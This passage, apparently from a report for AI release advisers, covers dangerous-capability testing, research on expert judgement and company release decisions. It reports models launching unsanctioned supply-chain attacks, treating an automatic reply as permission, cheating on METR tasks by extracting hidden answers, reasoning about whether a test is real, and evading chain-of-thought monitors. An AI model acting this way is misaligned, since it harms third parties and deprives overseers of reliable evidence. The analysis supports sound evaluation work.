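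The altered model still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's biology tests and on its cyber tests overall. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, the level under Critical in its safety rules. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's testing and concluded that even the altered model had not reached High.

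This is much better evidence about open weights than a refusal rate, but the conclusion depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. Most of the tests were also proxies of the kind that the laboratory trial calls into question. The study measured what an attacker could do with the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. That error was on the cautious side, because it would have made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Even with better testing, though, comparing each model only with its rivals can miss a large increase that builds up over many releases. If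 each new open-weight model is three points better than the last, no single release adds much, but ten in a row add thirty points. An adviser should therefore report how far a model is from a fixed danger level as well as from its nearest rival, as OpenAI did here.

Findings that an open-weight model is behind the frontier call for the same caution. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before the planned publication of its weights. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model trailed the leading American closed models. AISI had estimated that other recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. An open-weight model that trails the frontier can therefore still match a closed model that its developer restricted as dangerous half a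 year earlier.

Some developers hope to make open-weight models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked better for models of proteins, but that further training might undo the effect. Before relying on such filtering, advisers should ask whether anyone has tried to reverse it.

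### Break-ins on a simulated network

Testers can imitate a cyberattack more closely than a biological one, because a practice network runs real software. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network on which models or people practise attacks). The range represents a company with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

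Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, did so in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The test showed that the two models have the skills this network demanded, but the conditions were easier than AISI had intended. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, so the result applies to an attacker who already has such access. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, no security staff were watching, and the network was small and had no cloud services.

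Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, and he expected open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

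A failure on a range is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. In April, AISI found that the results of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were still improving when the model reached the limit on computing. The model also failed a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not measure what it could do with the equipment. Wallace and colleagues treated poor performance on ranges as a strong sign that a model lacks the skills for real attacks. That is reasonable only if the testers let the model continue until it stopped making progress, and if it failed at the part of the task they wanted to measure.

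Testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But Astra had defeated the hardened browser and operating system in OpenAI's tests, and AISI later saw it take over a hardened network in every completed run. These findings need not conflict, because the "hardened" targets were different in each evaluation. An adviser who reads that a model failed against hardened targets should ask what the targets were, how long the model had and where it started.

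### Attacks outside the assigned target

A model that can carry out an attack may or may not do so without being asked. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI by putting Astra into simulated hacking contests in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated all of the network's responses, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

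The researchers counted how often each model attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to plant malicious code in open-source software outside the contest to reach its target. Astra tried this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, an earlier model that faced fewer of the scenarios, never did.

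The 29.2% figure does not measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers asked for scenarios likely to provoke such behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block it. But some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have produced a higher figure.

In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most, the researchers added one sentence to the task saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Clear instructions evidently help, but a developer cannot rely on them alone.

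Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in these ten scenarios, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated the reply as approval. A company that counts a model's requests for permission as a safeguard should check that a person will answer them.

OpenAI's decoy tests ranked the models in the opposite order, since only Sol went for the decoys. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes another simulation in which Astra drew 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. These results can all be correct, because Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of temptation without learning to stay within its instructions generally.

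An adviser needs to know how closely each safety test resembles the model's training. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later to explain which tests it had built after training and how the decoy test was related to training. The company also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

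The behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation with access to the open internet, in which some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident. The incident cannot show how often Astra would do the same, but it makes the simulated attacks harder to dismiss as a product of the simulation.

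AISI designed its simulated contests around incidents of this sort, so they test for a kind of failure people had already seen. The institute acknowledges that how to find new kinds of failure is still an open technical question. A model that did well in the contests could still fail in a way nobody had thought to simulate.

### When the score depends on how cheating counts

A test can also stop giving a usable answer because the model has outgrown it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. Sol exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks did not allow, in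 one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

- as failures: 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40)
- left out: 71 hours (13 to 11,400)
- as successes: more than 270 hours

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. If a cheating attempt counts as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. If it counts as a success, the model gets as much credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate was also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

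Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An adviser who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem. If a company's rules required stronger safeguards above 40 hours, Sol would be below the threshold under METR's standard scoring and above it under either alternative. Since AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations that July, advisers should routinely ask for results under each scoring rule and check whether their recommendation changes.

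METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was probably the best evidence available, but a trend is a poor guide to models that depart from it, and advisers most need to hear about those models.

The evaluation was also not fully independent, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

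### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, so an adviser who knows only that it recognised the test cannot tell in which direction to correct the result. People usually worry that a model will hold back because it suspects a test, which would make it look better than it is. AISI's simulated contests may have had the opposite effect on Astra, which often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes gave the simulation as its reason for attacking. If it would have held back from a real target, the test made it look worse than it is.

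Astra's own explanations do not establish whether it attacked because it believed its targets were fake. It once claimed that a string of characters was fake because it was 63 characters long, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues suggest that such statements may justify an attack rather than cause it. They also report that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. They had made the simulation more realistic after early trials, but could not say how much of the difference between Astra and the older models came from awareness of the simulation.

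Hiding a test completely is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent that it had placed in a sealed-off environment after removing the clues it could think of. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This evidence is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's Astra model has more control than its predecessor over what appears in its reasoning, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

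The model thus behaved better but was also harder to observe, which casts some doubt on the improvement. METR had anticipated this problem in June. It was somewhat reassured by Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had reported it. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought an ordinary pre-release test could not check for this, because outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

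OpenAI's findings do not show that Astra conceals misbehaviour without being told to. But an adviser should not treat a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour as independent support for reassuring test results, because the same model produced both. Records of the model's behaviour during internal use, including the incidents, are a better check, provided the developer shares all of them.

### What each kind of evidence supports

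| Evidence | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory trial** (Hong and colleagues) | Models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help on average | The effect of newer models, of more skilled users and on a complete project |
| **Training for misuse** (Wallace and colleagues) | With the methods of 2025, gpt-oss stayed below o3 on most tests | Whether OpenAI rated o3 correctly, and what later methods can add |
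| **Simulated company network** (Help Net Security) | Two Astra models can take over a defended network from a foothold inside it | Whether they can get in from outside or escape a security team |
| **Simulated hacking contests** (Souly and colleagues) | Astra sometimes attacks outside its assigned target, even with clear instructions | How often it would do so in real use, and what other failures exist |
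| **Time horizon** (METR) | GPT-5.6 Sol cheats often, and estimates of its ability differ more than twentyfold | How long a task it can complete honestly |
| **Monitoring of written reasoning** (OpenAI) | Visible plans to break the rules are a reason for concern | Whether their absence reflects good behaviour or concealment |

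## Studies of how expert groups judge and how the public hears uncertainty

Advisers have to fill the gaps in these tests with their own judgement. Psychologists, economists and forecasters have measured how well groups share information, vote and predict. Hardly any of these studies involved decisions about releasing an AI model, so it matters how far each finding applies to such decisions.

### Facts that only one member knows

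Suppose four advisers are considering a model. All have read the developer's summary, which contains three reassuring findings: the model refused nearly all dangerous requests, trial users reported no serious problems, and its predecessor caused no known harm. Each adviser also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. One has heard that the testers ran out of time before the hardest tests. Another has heard that the model often remarked that it was being tested. The third knows that nearly all the trial users worked in one industry, and the fourth knows that a customer once got round the predecessor's safeguards.

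Each adviser therefore has three reasons to release the model and one reason to wait, but together they have three reasons to release it and four to wait. If the reasons are equally important, the group should wait, yet every member comes to the meeting favouring release.

Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a decision in which a group can see which option is best only if its members pool what each of them knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, and all three had four bad points. When every student read everything, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A. In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different pair for each student.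 Only 7 of these 38 groups (18%) chose A, although each group had all the information between its members and the researchers had warned the students that others might know things they did not.

Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. Where the researchers had arranged the facts to favour candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. In 52 of the experiment's 56 groups, the winning candidate had started with the most support or tied for the most.

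Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each adviser has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one adviser knows has a 30% chance of coming up, but a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In the example, the advisers would on average mention 2.3 of the three reassuring findings and only 1.2 of the four worrying ones. Adding two members who have read only the summary would raise the chance for each reassuring finding to 88% and leave it at 30% for each worrying one. Stasser and Titus thought that people also add to the bias by arguing for the option they already prefer.

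Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in 2012. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had them all, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Talking for longer does not necessarily help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much its members discussed the facts that only some of them had at the start. Advisers who go line by line through the developer's summary, which they all have, may therefore feel thorough without deciding any better.

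Later experiments suggest that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly even if every fact were shared, because people judge new facts by whether they fit their first preference. Disagreement at the start seems to help. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) found that dissent improved decisions even when nobody began with the right answer, and improved them more when somebody did. Stasser and Titus, however, found no benefit when members were split between two inferior candidates, and all seven groups that discovered A's merits happened to include at least two people who already favoured A.

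Unlike these students, who had to hand back their papers before the discussion and rely on memory, advisers can keep their papers, question staff and meet again. The researchers also divided the facts to mislead each member. A group can reach the right answer without sharing the facts that only one member knows if those facts point the same way as the ones everyone knows. The experiments show how badly groups cope with a misleading division of facts, but not how often real committees face one. Advisers on AI models probably face one fairly often, because they all receive the developer's summary, while doubts tend to start with individual testers.

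### What a committee's vote shows

The best statistics on how decision-makers treat advice come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts to vote on drugs. The votes are public, and the agency is free to ignore them. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined all 409 meetings of the drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with the agency's decisions, and the two matched in 262 cases (88%).

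Some of these matches would have happened by chance, because most votes and most decisions were favourable. Among new drugs, unrelated votes and decisions would have matched about 62% of the time. The actual figure for new drugs was also 88%, so the votes predicted the decisions.

A year after each advisory vote on a new drug, the FDA had followed negative votes about as often as positive ones (88% and 85%). A gap appeared later, as companies kept working on rejected drugs and new evidence came in. By November 2022 the agency had approved 97% of the drugs that received a positive vote, but had held back only 67% of those that received a negative one. Drugs approved after a negative vote took a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one.

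The agency usually did not reconvene the committee to consider the new evidence, and in a few cases it did not wait for the evidence. Advisers voted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results arrived, but the agency approved both before then. Similarly, an AI developer could at first accept an adviser's recommendation to wait for more tests of a model, then release the model later without asking the adviser again.

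A high rate of agreement does not show that the advisers influenced the agency. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the agency, predicted its decision, or sat on a committee that the agency had organised to favour the decision it preferred. The agency also chooses when to consult them, and it held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. A decision-maker that consulted advisers only when it expected them to agree could follow every vote without learning anything from them.

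The choice of members may also influence a committee's advice. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that half of the participants in 88 meetings were temporary members. Temporary members' recommendations matched the agency's action in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. Chance could easily explain the difference, though a study of 88 meetings could also miss a modest effect.

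The order of voting can matter too. FDA advisers used to vote one after another, so later voters knew how earlier ones had voted. In 2008 the agency recommended that they vote simultaneously. Under the old system, a sensible member could treat earlier votes as evidence and vote against his or her own assessment. *Making better decisions in groups* describes the same process, an information cascade, in financial bubbles, where traders buy because they assume that other buyers know something.

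Suppose 11 advisers each have a 70% chance of judging a drug correctly, and their errors are independent. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn. Each treats the earlier votes as evidence and follows his or her own judgement if the evidence is balanced. If the first two agree, the third will vote with them whatever he or she thinks, and so will everyone after that, so a vote of 11 to 0 may reflect the judgement of only two people. With voting in turn, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time.

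The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied sequential votes in FDA advisory committees and estimated that many members were willing to follow earlier voters against their own assessment. Comparing votes before and after the FDA switched to simultaneous voting cannot easily show how much the switch helped, because the drugs and the members changed too. Simultaneous voting also cannot stop members from influencing each other during the discussion.

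A yes-or-no vote can conceal doubt. If all 11 members of a committee think it only 55% likely that a drug's benefits exceed its risks, they will still vote 11 to 0 in its favor. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* notes a debate about whether votes capture members' uncertainty, although members explain their positions afterwards.

The FDA's committees have better evidence than most advisers on AI models, because they can usually study trials in patients. The public can also see how the committees voted and what the agency did. A company's safety group usually meets in private, so outsiders cannot calculate how often executives follow its advice. The drug statistics show only how often the agency and its advisers agreed, not which of them was right when they disagreed.

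### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In 1991 the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out a method for finding out which experts to trust. Scientists later used it to advise on the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Experts answer the real questions along with calibration questions from the same field, to which the organisers know the answers. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding, and a middle value that they think it is equally likely to fall above or below.

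Over 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below their stated range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from that pattern at least as far as the expert being scored. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores about 0.97. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 4, 4 and 7 scores about one in a million, because 12 of the 20 true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 18.

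Experts could avoid a poor calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by a measure of how informative the ranges are. The result determines the weight of each expert's answers to the real questions. Experts who score below a cut-off are given no weight.

Cooke and his colleagues have found that this weighting usually beats a simple average, even on calibration questions they had left out of the weight calculation. Critics such as the decision analyst Robert Clemen have questioned how large the advantage is on questions not used for scoring. For AI models, the harder problem is finding calibration questions that resemble the real one, because someone who predicts test scores well may not know what a novice could do with the same model in a laboratory.

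### Forecasts that were wrong in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

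The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. A government that had accepted the experts' timetable would have planned its safeguards against this fivefold increase at least five years too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. In its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, and the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts and superforecasters on its panel had since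 raised their expectations of AI's impact. It is too early to tell whether they raised them enough.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake when asked what people could do with AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The figures below are median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

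| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| **All forecasters** | 12% | 27% |
| **Superforecasters** | 8% | 16% |
| **Virologists** | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the sample included only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that general forecasters are better than specialists.

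Experts thought AI would take longer to pass a difficult test than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help a novice in practice. Raising every forecast to correct for the first mistake would have made the forecasts for the trial even worse. An adviser should therefore ask whether an expert is predicting a model's test score or its effect on people. The second mistake may shrink as models improve.

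Parry and colleagues also used an idea similar to Cooke's, singling out the 15 people who did best on 12 questions with known answers. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none were virologists. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. But the middle half of all the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Using only the best performers therefore changed the estimate much less than relying on a single forecaster could have.

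They estimated the risk at 0.3% after o3 had matched the virologists, although the earlier experts had said this development would raise it to 1.5%. The groups consisted of different people, and the later group was asked about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, so the results do not contradict each other. But a committee should not assume that when a warning sign appears, experts will raise their estimates as far as they said they would.

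After learning the result of the trial, 65 forecasters answered a second survey. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result.

### Agreement about safety measures

Advice also commonly comes from surveys of experts on how to reduce risk. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. Depending on the type of risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that outside audits before release would be. At least 91% considered each of the measures technically feasible.

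The survey is a useful record of what specialists favoured in 2024, before most of the incidents and release decisions that now shape the debate, but it cannot show that the measures work. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. An audit under those conditions may be very different from one in which the developer chooses the auditor and limits the auditor's access. Only about six of the experts came from industry, where people might have known more about the practical difficulties.

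The researchers also made agreement likely by looking partly for measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks, and by refining the list at a workshop of AI safety specialists. People who have read the same papers also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of 76 experts have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their opinions is only about as accurate as averaging three independent ones.

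Such agreement has been badly wrong in medicine. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to precede sudden death. The reasoning was plausible and widely accepted. In 1989 a large trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. The doctors' agreement had been a good reason to test the treatment.

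In its study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much certain measures would help. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with better protection against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. A committee can compare a reduction of that size with the cost of the measures, but it cannot do so with a percentage of experts who agree. These are forecasts, however, and part of the reduction depends on DNA suppliers that AI developers do not control.

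### Telling the public that the experts are unsure

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Some participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperature.

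On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty stated, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the uncertainty stated in words. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Average trust in the people who wrote the report was about 4.6 with or without a range, and 4.2 with the uncertainty stated in words.

In the first four experiments combined, giving a range reduced trust in the number by about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced it by more than half a standard deviation. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source, and words had a small effect. In the fifth experiment, run on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain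 but did not measurably reduce trust.

People reacted to uncertainty in the same way when the subject was contested. In the experiment on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in general, but uncertainty affected their trust no more than it affected anyone else's. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, found much the same in a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics, where giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

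Losing trust is also not always harmful, since someone who learns that a number is uncertain has good reason to rely on it less. Officials should worry more about whether the public trusts them, and in these experiments giving a range hardly affected that trust.

However, advisers on untestable hazards may have no range to give. Uncertainty expressed only in words, such as "We cannot rule out that this model could attack hospitals", reduced trust most, perhaps partly because readers cannot tell how large the uncertainty is. Advisers could sometimes add a limit, such as the highest failure rate consistent with their tests. But for many hazards any figure would be a guess, and a precise-looking range would make advisers seem to know more than they do.

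These results are less useful for judging whether stating uncertainty would cause alarm. In the first experiment, it had no significant effect on how participants felt, but they were reading about unemployment, tigers and the climate. They were not deciding whether to vaccinate a child or eat beef, as people were when the scientists advising on BSE toned down their report. A warning that people might catch a fatal disease could change their behaviour even if it did not reduce their trust in the experts. The experiments do not show how many people would overreact, or how many would take a sensible precaution they would otherwise have missed.

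These studies also did not test what happens when a confident statement turns out to be wrong. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warned that people may react badly if they "end up feeling misled", as many in Britain did over BSE in 1996. An official who leaves out the uncertainty may avoid a small loss of trust now but risks a larger one if the advice has to change.

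## Company decisions to release, restrict or withhold models, 2019 to 2026

AI companies have been warning the public about uncertain dangers since February 2019, when OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. Companies usually announce their decisions about releasing models and publish some test results, but they rarely publish the advice they received, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the advisers agreed or what conditions they set. Most of the record comes from the companies, and outsiders have confirmed only parts of it.

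### GPT-2, the first staged release

GPT-2 could write passable English on almost any subject, which few programs could do at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. No test could show how many people would try, or whether GPT-2 would serve them better than cheap human writers. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Many newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the model too dangerous to release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that accuses AI companies of using fear as marketing, still repeats this account.

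OpenAI decided on each further release of GPT-2 itself, after consulting outside researchers. It published larger versions in May and August 2019 and the largest on 5 November, and meanwhile let four research groups study the unreleased versions. Its final report, which Solaiman led, describes their findings. In a Cornell University study, readers rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so the last release added little risk from more believable text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

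OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, though it warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine-written articles, it will flag about six articles in every hundred, of which only one will be machine-written.

In August two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November, OpenAI had some reassuring evidence and less to gain by withholding its own model. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor influenced the company's decision, just as they could not tell why the American biosecurity board changed its vote on the H5N1 papers.

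### A test in India without the safety board

By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most advanced models. Late that year Microsoft tested in India, without the joint board's approval, a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which executives had not mentioned it.

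Nobody knew how the model would behave in conversation with ordinary users. The board could have learned something about this from the test, since at least one user complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 about rude replies from the Bing chatbot. Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023, and within days its replies included threats to some users and a declaration of love to a journalist.

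When *The New York Times* reported the Indian test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that the test had included results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The public learned from former insiders, about a year and a half after the test, that a company had bypassed its advisers. The episode also shows why a safety board's rules have to define "release", since Microsoft could call this a small test even though it gave people outside both companies access to an unreleased model.

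### Classifying a model as dangerous to be safe

In 2025 two companies began to apply stronger safeguards to models that they had not shown to be dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards on 22 May. Its policy required extra protection for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but said it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone.

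OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated the system as High risk in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies released their models on the day they announced the classification, adding safeguards without delaying release. The safeguards were mainly filters for a narrow range of dangerous requests and better protection of the weights against theft. Because most users lost very little, weak evidence of danger was enough to justify these measures, though it would have been a poor reason to withhold either model altogether.

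Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices later suggested that this danger was smaller than the companies had feared. But the results came out nine months after Anthropic had to decide, and the trial did not study skilled users.

Anthropic's decision had a weakness unrelated to biology, because the company set the standard it had to meet. Under its policy, the chief executive and a senior colleague known as the responsible scaling officer decide which safeguards a model needs. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed the security standard that was about to apply for the first time, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights. There are good arguments for the change, because such insiders are extremely hard to stop. But given the timing, outsiders may reasonably suspect that Anthropic chose a standard it could pass.

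### Mythos Preview, withheld in April

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it judged that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that general release would help attackers. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became widely available. In June it began selling Fable 5, a related model with safeguards against misuse, but the US government later suspended that model.

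Anthropic still considered these abilities potentially harmful. Its system card for the June models stated that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic relied on the safeguards and limited who could use the model without them.

Withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, by the company's own estimate. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June, and he thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay probably also gave defenders several months, since AISI had found open-weight models about that far behind on cyber tasks. AISI also tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it was capable of cyberattacks. Nobody has published a count of the attacks that the delay prevented, and such a count may be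 impossible.

The restriction may also have failed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, when, according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model. If so, Anthropic's selection of trustworthy users mattered less than the security of every supplier and account that provided access.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

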